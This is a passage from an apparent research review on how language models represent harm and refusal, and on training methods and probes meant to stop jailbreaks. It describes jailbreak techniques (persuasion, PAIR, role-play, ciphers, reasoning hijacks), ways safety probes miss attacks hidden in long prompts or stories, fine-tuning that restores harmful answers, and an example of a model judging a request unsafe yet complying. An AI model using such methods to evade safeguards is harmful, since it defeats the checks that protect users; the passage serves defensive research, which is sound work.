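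The refusal direction is harder to interpret. It changed the correct answer about the bomb to "No", which Zhao and colleagues attribute to a preference for words of refusal rather than a change in the model's judgement of bombs. But answering "No" to a factual question differs from declining to answer it. The result also means that a model's stated judgement can be wrong because of something that affects only its choice of words, so the verbal tests of recognition described earlier call for caution.

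In Llama 2, the cosine similarity of the two directions was only about 0.1, where 1 would mean they were the same and 0 that they were at right angles. Random directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero, so the two may be slightly related, but each accounts for very little of the other.

### What jailbreaks change

When a model has separate directions for harm and refusal, a jailbreak can succeed either by making the request look harmless or by suppressing refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts generally reduced the refusal signal, while the harm signal remained strong for some of them. Further training that made a model accept harmful requests also had little effect on its harm signal.

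Latent Guard, a detector based on this finding, classifies a prompt by whether its activation is closer to the harmful or the harmless group. It was tested on jailbreaks that had worked on the model. On persuasion prompts for Qwen2, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model. So in about three quarters of these successful attacks, the model's activations contained a harm signal that had not led the model to refuse. This is encouraging for the proposal, because persuasion was also the most successful attack on the refusal-trained model described at the start.

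In the remaining quarter, even a perfect link between this signal and refusal would not have helped. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that the harmfulness direction also varies more between categories of risk than the refusal direction does. A harmfulness direction averaged over known categories may therefore fit a new kind of harm less well. According to *HARC* (2026), jailbreaks can also weaken the harm signal, since they suppress both directions before the answer begins.

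### Whether producing harm and recognising it use the same weights

Directions describe a model's activations, not the weights that training changes. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual weights that a model needs to write harmful answers. They set some weights to zero, which is called pruning, and tested which abilities suffered.

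They began with harmful requests and the answers that a jailbroken copy of the model gave to them. The loss was −log p(response | prompt), so "generate" here means writing an answer. For each weight W they calculated

I = W · ∂loss/∂W

Setting a weight W to zero changes the loss on a harmful answer by about −I, where I is W times the gradient of that loss. If W is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.2, then I is −0.1, and removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.1, making the harmful answer less probable. The researchers ranked the weights by how much they supported harmful answers, then excluded those that also mattered for ordinary answers. This left 40,000 to 80,000 of the model's eight billion weights, or 0.0005% to 0.001%.

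Pruning these few weights sharply reduced harmful answers in all three main models, which had 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The effect held when the researchers forced the answer to begin helpfully, disabled refusal, or did both. With refusal disabled, the pruned models often produced incoherent text in response to harmful requests. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size had no such effect. Pruning weights found from examples of one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced other kinds, such as hate speech.

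General ability mostly survived, though the models followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests, including some for financial advice.

Orgad and colleagues compared four abilities: writing harmful answers, refusing harmful requests, explaining why a request is harmful, and detecting harm. They used the same method to find the most important weights for each ability, and the four sets hardly overlapped. Pruning the weights for writing harmful answers left the other three abilities largely intact, and damaging refusal left the ability to write harmful answers intact.

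After pruning, the models often refused even to explain or classify harm, so the researchers supplied the opening words of the reply when testing these abilities. The models could then do both. An ordinary user, who would not supply those words, would have found the pruned models less able to discuss harm than these results suggest.

The method also exaggerates how separate the abilities are, because it deliberately avoids pruning weights that matter for ordinary text. A weight that helps the model both understand a request and write a harmful answer would probably be spared. Orgad and colleagues say the pruned weights are necessary but not sufficient for harmful answers. When they kept only those weights, the model stopped working. The result concerns a small, specialised part of a process that mostly uses the same weights as everything else the model does.

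Pruning also left all or much of the knowledge needed to write harmful answers in the remaining weights. Training the pruned model on 30 harmful examples largely restored those answers, although some had the form of instructions without usable content.

### What separate weights would mean for joint training

Since a loss for judging harm can change a model's answers only through shared weights, the size of its effect depends on how the gradients of the two losses line up. After one small training step on the judging loss, with learning rate η, the loss on answers changes by about

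−η · (g_judge · g_answer)

where each g is a list with one gradient per weight. The dot product multiplies the two entries for each weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are three weights, with g_judge = (0.9, 0.1, 0). If g_answer is the same, the dot product is 0.82, and learning to judge also improves the answers. If g_answer is (0, 0.1, 0.9), the dot product is 0.01 and the answers hardly change. It can also be negative, in which case learning to judge makes the answers worse.

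In a JEM, both losses depend on the same logits, which favours transfer between the two tasks. The pruning study suggests that transfer may be less likely in a language model, because the weights most specific to detecting harmful text are mostly different from those most specific to writing it.

This is still weak evidence against joint training. Orgad and colleagues compared only the most important weights for each ability, at most about one in 100,000, and the two losses could interact through the rest. They also studied finished models and trained none of them on both tasks. Joint training might create connections that existing models lack.

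Training can change how separable these abilities are. Across the published training checkpoints of the OLMo-3-7B series, harmful answers became easier to remove without damaging general ability as safety training progressed. When the researchers disabled refusal, this separation disappeared in the checkpoint taken after supervised fine-tuning, but part of it remained after the next stage, which trained the model to prefer some answers to others. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which follows instructions but had no explicit safety training, showed no separation with refusal disabled.

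Separate weights help a defence that links refusal to recognition, because an attack that restores harmful writing or disables refusal need not destroy the ability to recognise harm. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the harm signal survived further training on harmful requests. The link is still a weakness, because an attacker can damage it while leaving recognition intact.

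### Probes on unfamiliar prompts

All of this depends on whether the harm signal works on prompts unlike those used to find it. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes that read the last token of a prompt, each trained on one set of harmful prompts and one set of harmless ones. On new prompts from the same two sets, accuracy was above 98%. The table shows accuracy on other sets when the harmless training set was Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

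| Model | Harmful training set | Familiar sets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTails | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

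Wang and colleagues describe the probes' accuracy losses as 15 to 99 percentage points, but their full results show that accuracy fell far more on the harmful sets (56 to 99 points) than on the harmless set (4 to 21 points). The probes labelled most unfamiliar prompts harmless.

An accuracy of 0% is worse than guessing, which suggests that the probe learned a systematic but wrong rule. It may have learned to treat questions as harmful, since ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca mostly of instructions. AdvBench's harmful prompts are instructions, so such a probe would label them all harmless.

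These figures also depend on a fixed threshold. If every new harmful prompt scored 0.4 and every harmless one 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 would give 0% accuracy on the harmful set even though the probe ranked the two groups perfectly. Accuracy alone can't show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from a bad threshold and how much from a bad direction.

Wang and colleagues ran several controls to find out what the probes had learned.

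- **Word counts.** Naive Bayes, the old spam-filtering method, was usually more than 95% accurate on the familiar sets using only words and short phrases. A probe therefore doesn't need to detect harm to do well on them.
- **Harmless substitutes.** GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in each prompt but kept its structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled 63–92% of these prompts harmful.
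- **New phrasing.** When GPT-4o rewrote the substitutes in a different form, with the same harmless meaning, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.
- **Alarming words.** On harmless prompts with vocabulary such as "kill a Python process", the probes raised false alarms 40–80% of the time.

The substitutes and their rewritten versions provide the best evidence. Both are harmless and differ mainly in form, so a probe that detected harm should have accepted both. Probes on the first layer, where the model has hardly processed the text, were already 94–98% accurate on familiar data. Using a middle layer, a different type of classifier or a model without safety training did not solve the problem.

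### A bad probe or a missing signal

A probe can fail even when the activations contain exactly the information it needs. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, and the second is +3 for blunt wording and −3 for polite wording. If all the harmful training prompts are blunt and all the harmless ones polite, the difference in means is

(1, 3) − (−1, −3) = (2, 6)

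A polite harmful request has the activation (1, −3). Its score is 2 × 1 + 6 × (−3) = −16, so the probe labels it harmless even though the first number is still +1. If each class had contained equal numbers of blunt and polite prompts, the direction would have been (2, 0) and the request would have scored +2.

Wang and colleagues found evidence of this kind of failure in real models. When they asked three models to classify prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, accuracy was between 96.5% and 99.8%. The models could evidently recognise these prompts as harmful, even though the probes failed on them. Wang and colleagues did not report how the models classified the harmless substitutes, so the models may share some of the probes' mistakes.

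The harmfulness direction of Zhao and colleagues could have the same weakness, since it is also a difference between two groups of prompts. But their evidence is stronger than probe accuracy. Harmless prompts that the model refused still grouped with other harmless prompts, and adding the direction changed the model's answer about a cake. These results would be unlikely if the direction tracked only the form of a sentence.

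In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) show how much a probe's design matters. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data included harmless security questions that resemble attacks but no very long prompts and no jailbreaks from the test set. The last row of the table below gives the result of asking the model in words instead of using a probe.

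| Detector | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, best window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked in words | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

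The linear probe scores each token and averages the scores, which dilutes a short attack inside a long prompt. If 50 harmful tokens score +4 and 99,950 harmless ones score −1, the average is −0.9975, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but this doesn't prevent dilution enough over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The last design averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, which in this example is +4.

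The linear probe missed most jailbreaks even though Gemini's activations contained signs of them, which the attention probe found in all but 2.4% of cases. Using the highest score in a prompt can cause false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has many chances to trigger one. Another design that did this flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

The results are harder to interpret for the stories, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as part of a narrative. The best-window probe missed 42.5% of them and the model missed 20.7% when asked, so in at least 21.8% of the stories the model detected an attack that the probe missed. A variant of the probe that combined the scores differently missed 23.0%, but it flagged nearly twice as many of the harmless security questions. For the stories that both the model and the probes missed, the signal may be absent, or nobody may have found how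 to read it.

Kramár and colleagues used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini products, but state that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

### More training data

Wang and colleagues trained their probes on only one harmful and one harmless collection, so the probes could easily learn differences between the two other than harm. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, training probes on all but one dataset at a time and testing them on the one left out. With Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 under the usual test, where every dataset appears in training, and 0.912 on datasets left out. Across four models, AUROC dropped by 8 to 16.5 points.

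An average AUROC of 0.912 is still far above chance, so some of what these probes learned transfers, but performance varied widely across datasets and models. At a fixed threshold, the Llama probe detected 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench when each was left out of training. It detected 99% of a set of attacks on software agents, while a probe on a small Qwen model detected none of them.

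Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. Its accuracy was 89% using the model's activations and up to 96.6% using features that a second network extracted from those activations. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so identifying the dataset often reveals whether a prompt is malicious.

When Fomin deleted the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell by 1.75 points. Deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the directions that identify datasets seem to overlap with those that identify attacks. Six other standard remedies also failed to close the gap. Removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts barely changed AUROC, and Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the drop.

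The label "malicious" covers requests for dangerous information, attempts to extract a password in a game, and instructions hidden in an email to mislead an agent. Some of these are security problems but not harmful requests in the usual sense. A probe may transfer poorly between them partly because they have little in common, even if the model represents harm reliably.

### Prompting the model to classify

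In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tried to improve the activations instead of the probe. They added a short instruction after the user's message, such as telling the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign, and placed the probe at the end of the instruction. The system then discards the added text, so the user's answer is unaffected. This adds little computation because the model doesn't have to process the original prompt again.

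They again tested on datasets the probe had not been trained on. They ranked the malicious prompts in each of nine collections against the same set of harmless prompts, so that differences between harmless prompts would not affect the comparison. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in points out of 100, compared with adding nothing.

| Text added after the message | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
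|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| An instruction to read carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Classify the input as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify it as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

Asking the model for a classification improved the probe in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset, mostly where the original probe was weak. On HarmBench, the Llama probe's AUROC rose from about 0.81 to 0.91. The improvement was small for Qwen, whose probe was already close to the maximum. More elaborate probes, of the kind Kramár and colleagues use, also improved.

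The result for A and B is surprising because the instruction doesn't define the letters. For Llama and Gemma, using the letters improved the ranking about as much as naming the real categories, although the real names helped more when the threshold allowed only 1% false alarms. One explanation is that being asked to sort the input makes the model represent different kinds of attack more similarly. On Gemma, a direction learned from some sources had an AUROC of 0.74 on others without the instruction and 0.93 with it.

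This supports the view that a better method of reading the model can recover information that an ordinary probe misses. It doesn't show that the information concerns harm, and David and Fomin explicitly avoid that claim. Their instruction is a fixed pattern, the kind of surface feature that misled Wang and colleagues' probes, although they use the same one for malicious and harmless prompts.

The clearer signal is also difficult to use for refusal, because it appears only after the added instruction, and the model writes its answer without that instruction. A developer could use the probe to block the request from outside the model, but training the model to refuse based on that signal would require the signal to be present when the model answers normally.

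## Whether training a model to judge harm makes its answers safer

The most direct test is to train a language model only to judge harm and then check whether its answers become safer. If they do, the improvement must come either from weights that judging and answering share, or from the model using its new skill unprompted while it reasons. Other methods reward the model for acting on its judgement, or make it write its judgement before it answers.

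### Training only on critiques

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, using three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Their method, SInternal, has four steps.

1. The model writes eight answers to each of about 3,900 prompts, roughly half of them harmful.
2. A stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, reads each prompt and answer with a list of safety concerns. It writes a short critique that ends by calling the answer safe or unsafe.
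3. The researchers keep a harmful prompt only if the model answered it both safely and unsafely, and they use one answer of each kind. For a harmless prompt they use one answer.
4. The model trains on the resulting 6,000 or so examples with the loss

loss = −log p(critique, verdict | safety concerns, prompt, answer)

The answer appears only as input, so no example shows the model how to respond to a harmful request. The table gives results for the 14B model, and all columns but the last are attack success rates (ASR). STAR-1, the main comparison, trains the model to imitate safe reasoning followed by safe answers. The lower rows add reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a guard model labels safe but gives no reward for refusing harmless prompts.

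| Training | Plain requests | WildJailbreak | Fortress | HCoT | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 44.4% | 52.6% | 100% | 95.6% |
| STAR-1 | 0.6% | 18.4% | 28.2% | 100% | 94.0% |
| SInternal | 0.6% | 6.8% | 19.2% | 90% | 98.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.0% | 4.4% | 12.2% | 96% | 99.2% |
| STAR-1, then reinforcement learning | 0.0% | 3.6% | 7.8% | 98% | 96.0% |
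| SInternal, then reinforcement learning | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.2% | 62% | 99.2% |

Learning to judge answers made the model's own answers much safer without increasing over-refusal. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 44.4% to 6.8%. The smaller models also improved more with SInternal than with STAR-1 on this test. The 7B model's rate was 21.6% with SInternal and 30.0% with STAR-1, and the 8B model's was 13.6% with SInternal and 18.4% with STAR-1. STAR-1 was slightly better on plain requests.

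The comparison with STAR-1 isn't closely matched, because STAR-1 has only about 2,000 examples and the researchers compensated with extra passes through the data. Half of SInternal's prompts also come from WildJailbreak. When describing the rival methods, Zhang and colleagues say they trained only on direct requests so that the jailbreaks would be unfamiliar.

Reinforcement learning alone reached 4.4% on WildJailbreak, so rewarding safe answers directly worked at least as well there as training only on judging. Combining the two worked best, and only the combination made much difference to HCoT, an attack that hijacks the model's reasoning with a compliant chain of thought. HCoT still succeeded 62% of the time against the 14B model and 38% against the 8B model.

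The researchers also measured verification by F1, with unsafe answers as the positive class. SInternal raised the 14B model's score from 71.1 to 89.3 and the 7B model's from 48.4 to 85.9. Claude 4 Sonnet supplied both the training critiques and the correct labels for this test, so part of the gain may reflect agreement with Claude's standards.

STAR-1 made the 14B model's answers safer but lowered its verification score from 71.1 to 53.9. SInternal shows that better judging can accompany safer answers, but a model can also become safer while getting worse at judging answers.

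### The critique matters more than the verdict

Zhang and colleagues removed each part of the training examples in turn. The figures are ASRs for the 14B model.

| Training examples contain | Plain requests | WildJailbreak | Fortress |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.2% | 44.4% | 52.6% |
| Verdict only | 2.9% | 22.4% | 46.8% |
| Critique only | 7.3% | 7.6% | 18.8% |
| Both | 0.6% | 6.8% | 19.2% |

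The verdict-only version is the closest to adding a classification loss to a chatbot. It halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, so learning to label harm did transfer to answering, but it did little on Fortress, a set of disguised requests about national security and public safety. Training on critiques without verdicts produced nearly all of the benefit on both.

Writing a critique is a form of answer generation. A model trained on critiques has practised writing about who might get hurt and how, and this reasoning can reappear in its chain of thought when it handles a request. Training on one-word labels gives it no such practice. The critique-only version still learns to judge, but it does so by writing arguments about possible violations.

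Training a model on its own answers worked somewhat better than training it on another model's. The 8B model's attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 48.4% to 13.6% when it trained on its own set, and to 19.6% when it swapped sets with the 7B model, so most of the improvement remained after the swap. Using a more detailed list of safety concerns made almost no difference.

### Safe answers with and without a check

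If the model applies its new skill while reasoning, its chains of thought should show it. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read the 14B model's reasoning on WildJailbreak prompts and decide whether it contained safety verification and whether the outcome was safe. SInternal verified in 50.4% of cases, and 99.2% of those ended safely. Overall, 78.8% of its responses were safe. The safety of the remaining responses follows from these figures:

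(0.788 − 0.504 × 0.992) / (1 − 0.504) = 0.58

The same calculation for the other versions gives the fourth column below.

| Training | Verified | Safe if verified | Safe if not verified | Safe overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 100% | 17% | 30.4% |
| STAR-1 | 28.4% | 95.8% | 45% | 59.6% |
| SInternal | 50.4% | 99.2% | 58% | 78.8% |

GPT-4o was a stricter judge than the guard model behind the earlier figures, which called 93.2% of SInternal's answers safe.

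More frequent verification doesn't account for the whole improvement. If SInternal's unverified responses had been as unsafe as the original model's, about 58% of its responses would have been safe. The other 20 points come from responses in which GPT-4o found no sign of verification. This would be expected if learning to judge also changed the weights that produce answers.

However, verified and unverified responses aren't comparable, because the model itself determines which prompts it verifies. Suppose a model gets 100 harmful prompts. It refuses the 40 most obvious ones and answers the other 60, but it mentions the danger in only 10 of its refusals. All 10 verified responses are safe, compared with 30 of the 90 unverified ones. If training then makes the model mention the danger in all 40 refusals and changes nothing else, the verification rate quadruples and every verified response is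 still safe, but the model still answers 60 harmful requests.

GPT-4o's instructions make this more likely, because they count any recognition of a risk as verification. A model that is about to refuse will often say why, so a success rate near 100% is almost guaranteed, and even the untrained model had one. The 58% could also be misleading in either direction. It understates SInternal's improvement on the unverified prompts if SInternal verifies the easiest ones, since the rest are then unusually hard, and overstates it if SInternal verifies prompts that used to succeed as attacks. Deleting the safety reasoning from randomly chosen chains of thought, and letting the model continue from there, would give a better estimate of how much the check matters.

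The smaller models' results are weaker evidence that training on judging improves unverified answers more than training on imitation does. By the same calculation, 29% of the 7B model's unverified responses were safe with SInternal and 34% with STAR-1. For the 8B model, the figures were 45% and 46%, and overall safety was almost equal, at 65.2% and 64.8%. One published row for these models must contain an error, because it lists 20.8% of the untrained 8B model's responses as safe overall but 26.4% as both verified and safe.

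### The model's own judgement as a reward

SInternal leaves open how the model uses its judgement of harm, whereas *SDGO* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025) builds that judgement into a reward. Some of the researchers behind it also developed SAGE, the instruction to check a task for harm before responding. The paper starts from the finding that Qwen2.5-72B, when asked, labelled each of 500 ReNeLLM jailbreaks harmful but defended against only 21% of them.

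In SDGO, the model answers a prompt and then judges both the request and its answer. The two judgements determine the reward.

| | Answer judged safe | Answer judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Request judged harmful | +1 | −1 |
| Request judged safe | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The model also judges whether a safe answer suits the request. If the answer doesn't, the reward changes sign, which penalises needless refusals. Training ran for three rounds of 2,000 prompts, including harmless requests, both plain and wrapped in jailbreak prompts.

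The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares eight answers to the same prompt. It makes an answer more or less probable according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of the eight answers are safe and suitable and six are harmful. If the model judges the request harmful, the rewards are +1 and −1, with an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. The advantages are 1.73 and −0.58. If it judges the request safe, the rewards, their average and their standard deviation all halve, so the advantages stay the same. The larger rewards for requests judged harmful therefore have no effect when the model gives the request the same label all eight times. The suitability judgement instead links refusal to recognising harm, because a refusal suits a harmful request but not a harmless one.

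The table shows attack success rates (ASRs) for Qwen2.5-7B. PAIR and GPTFuzzer are attacks that were not used in training, tested with 50 prompts each. ReNeLLM and CodeAttack were used in training but are tested here on new requests, with 100 prompts each.

| Training | PAIR | GPTFuzzer | ReNeLLM | CodeAttack | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 20% | 80% | 72% | 51% |
| Imitating Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers | 10% | 0% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
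| SDGO | 4% | 0% | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Harm labels only | 14% | 18% | 71% | 80% | 46% |
| SDGO, then harm labels | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

SDGO, which trains a model using only its own judgement of harm, nearly eliminated successful attacks. On new kinds of attack its advantage over training the model to imitate Claude was tiny, with two of 50 attacks succeeding rather than five. But it caused less over-refusal. Qwen refused 6% of harmless prompts that looked harmful after SDGO, compared with 17% after imitation.

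Ding and colleagues also trained models to label 2,520 harmful prompts. Without SDGO, this lowered the model's ASR only from 51% to 46%, and attacks with CodeAttack became more successful. After SDGO, training on the same labels lowered ASR from 3% to 0%. The researchers take this as evidence that SDGO links judging to answering, but the improvement amounts to eight answers out of 300. The small effect without SDGO isn't strong evidence against transfer either, because every prompt was harmful and a model could fit the labels by always replying "Harmful". SInternal's verdicts covered both safe and unsafe answers, and training on those alone had a larger effect.

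In the ablations, mismatches between judgement and behaviour fell in each of the three rounds, and sampling more than eight answers per prompt brought no further gain. Ding and colleagues credit the harm-based reward with reducing mismatches by more than 65% for Qwen and 35% for Llama. The ablation doesn't separate the judgement of the request from the judgement of the answer.

A self-judged reward also reinforces the model's errors in judging harm. If the model misclassifies a harmful answer of its own as safe, it gives that answer a positive reward and becomes more likely to write similar ones.

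### Checking a draft before answering

A jailbreak can hide the purpose of a request, but a useful answer to it usually has to contain the harmful content. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, built a training method, ReSA, on this observation. The model first writes a short summary of the answer it would give, in a section hidden from the user. It then compares the summary with safety policies, and finally answers or refuses. The final answer depends directly on the written check:

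p(answer | prompt, summary, check)

ReSA therefore doesn't need judging to influence answering through shared weights, because the judgement is part of the text from which the model continues.

Several models produced the data, which contains about 80,000 examples. Dolphin, an uncensored model, answered the harmful prompts, Qwen2.5-72B summarised the answers, and Llama 3.3 70B wrote the safety analyses. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) for Llama-3.1-8B, as judged by Llama Guard 3. PAP uses persuasion, while PAIR and TAP repeatedly revise a prompt based on the target model's replies. Training did not include TAP. The average covers seven attack conditions and plain requests.

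| Training | PAP | PAIR | TAP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 73.8% | 57.5% | 49.9% |
| 262,000 WildJailbreak examples with ordinary answers | 24.0% | 67.1% | 39.6% | 28.3% |
| ReSA | 3.2% | 30.4% | 15.0% | 9.5% |
| ReSA format with reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 3.2% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The reinforcement learning also used Llama Guard 3 for its reward, so the result in the last row could partly reflect the model being fitted to its judge, but two other judges also ranked it first. ReSA's training data included PAP and PAIR prompts, but a version trained only on WildJailbreak prompts still did better than ordinary answers on several attacks.

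A small amount of data produced most of the effect. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of safe responses, averaged over plain requests and three kinds of jailbreak, was 49% before training, 88% after training on 100 ReSA examples and 94% after training on all 80,000. A hundred examples are too few to teach a model much about the many kinds of harm, but they can teach it to stop and use what it already knows, which is the effect the proposal relies on. Training on 100 examples did increase over-refusal, with the share of harmless prompts answered falling from 93% to 87%. With 5,000 examples, that share was 95%.

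Cao and colleagues also built their own version of Deliberative Alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about safety policies before answering. Unlike ReSA, it doesn't draft an answer first. Its average attack success rate on two attacks was 10.0%, compared with 6.7% for ReSA. Most of ReSA's benefit on these attacks may therefore come from reasoning about safety, and a smaller part from judging a draft.

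### Reasoning with and without a judgement

Longer reasoning might improve safety even if the model never explicitly judged anything. Wang and colleagues, who had found refusal training weak against disguised requests, tested this in stages. They had GPT-4o write step-by-step responses to harmful requests under a set of guidelines, then trained the small model on the responses with the guidelines removed. Under the full guidelines, GPT-4o had to try several approaches to the problem, reflect regularly, give a safety score between 0 and 1, and take that score into account in its final answer.

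The ablation used the smaller of their two training sets.

| Training responses contain | ASR, role-play | ASR, cipher |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 31.5% | 50.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.0% | 2.5% |
| Reasoning, reflection and a safety score | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| The same, with an answer based on the score | 4.5% | 0.5% |

Reasoning without an explicit score was enough to stop the cipher attack but did almost nothing against role-play. The improvement against role-play came from adding a judgement and then requiring the answer to follow it. Without that requirement, the model could judge correctly and still comply with the harmful request. In one example, a role-play prompt asked for a plan for a violent protest. The model gave its own reasoning a safety score of 0.0 and then wrote the plan.

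The full method, trained on the larger dataset, also puts the earlier result from taking the best of 64 answers in context.

| Attack | Refusal training, one answer | Refusal training, best of 64 | Reasoning, one answer | Reasoning, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 45.5% | 5.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Cipher | 58.0% | 16.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50.0% | 20.0% | 17.0% | 0% |
| Persuasion | 92.0% | 32.0% | 44.0% | 4.0% |

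On the first three attacks, one answer from the reasoning model was at least as safe as the best of 64 from the refusal-trained model. This fits the researchers' view that refusal training leaves useful knowledge unused, though the earlier caveat about random refusals still applies. Persuasion attacks remained difficult for the reasoning model, and two methods that train a model's activations did much better against them.

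A safety reminder also helped the reasoning model. PAIR broke it on 68% of requests, but adding an instruction to consider safety "even in virtual situation" lowered this to 14%. The same instruction left the refusal-trained model at 96%. Wang and colleagues tested helpfulness on coding, mathematics and tool use, which gives little information about over-refusal.

### Teaching a model to ignore the wrapping

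Consistency training pursues the same goal without any judging task. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, start from the fact that a model often refuses a plain request and answers the same request inside a story. They record the model's response to the plain version and train it to give that response to the wrapped version:

loss = −log p(response to plain prompt | wrapped prompt)

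Nobody has to label the prompt as harmful or write a refusal. The training teaches the model to treat the wrapping as background, in the sense used earlier for text classifiers. Irpan and colleagues found that this reduced jailbreaks in Gemini 2.5 Flash and worked better than a variant that matches activations instead of words.

A fixed set of recorded responses can teach the model their surface form. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) have the model write a new response to the wrapped prompt at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model sees only the plain request and scores each token of that response. The penalty for a token is

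log p_model(token | wrapped prompt, earlier tokens) − log p_frozen(token | plain prompt, earlier tokens)

Suppose the model opens with "Sure", which has a probability of 0.6 under the model and 0.001 under the frozen copy. The penalty is log(0.6/0.001) = 6.4, so training makes this opening much less likely. If the model opens with "Sorry", which has a probability of 0.3 under the model and 0.9 under the frozen copy, the penalty is log(0.3/0.9) = −1.1, so training makes this opening more likely.

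Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests and PAIR jailbreaks of them. On a fixed test of 100 new requests, the models' attack success rates fell from 32%, 38% and 36% to 0%, 0% and 1%, and they stayed about as low when the researchers trained an attacker against each model. The version with recorded responses did nearly as well on the fixed test (0%, 4% and 0%), but it cut one model's accuracy on three general benchmarks to single digits (gpt-oss-20b). The fixed test used the same kind of jailbreak as training, so it measures generalisation to new requests more than to new kinds of jailbreak.

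These results show that a model can learn to refuse disguised harmful requests without being trained to judge harm. Consistency training still relies on a form of judgement, because it uses the model's refusal of the plain request as the label for the disguised one. If the model answers the plain request, the training won't teach it to refuse the disguised version. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites evidence that the method can even strengthen misbehaviour a model already has.

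Wrapping can also change what a request means. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the plain request is for a phishing script and the wrapped one is for a film scene in which a scammer tries to trick a victim. They present the trained model's refusal as a success, but such a scene could be harmless, depending on how much usable detail it contains. A model trained to ignore the film framing would not make that distinction, which a model that judged its draft could make.

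### What the stronger model contributes

Claude 4 Sonnet wrote SInternal's critiques, so the small models may have improved by absorbing Claude's ideas about safety rather than by learning to judge. Wang and colleagues' study offers some evidence against this explanation. GPT-4o wrote both the plain refusals and the reasoned responses, and the models trained on reasoned responses were far safer than those trained on refusals. The choice of teacher can't explain that difference, though reasoned responses convey much more of what the teacher knows than plain refusals do.

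*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project by some of the SInternal researchers, used no reasoning from a teacher. It told the model to assess the safety of each prompt in writing and then answer. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for refusing prompts labelled harmful and penalised it for refusing those labelled harmless. A separate reward encouraged helpful answers. Nothing scored the content of the safety assessment, so the model had to find reasoning that led to the right decision.

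| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | ASR, WildGuardTest | ASR, PAIR | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 67.7% | 88.9% |
| Plain refusals | 18.5% | 11.5% | 86.5% |
| Reasoning copied from examples | 9.4% | 8.6% | 74.9% |
| AlphaAlign | 6.4% | 4.6% | 91.3% |

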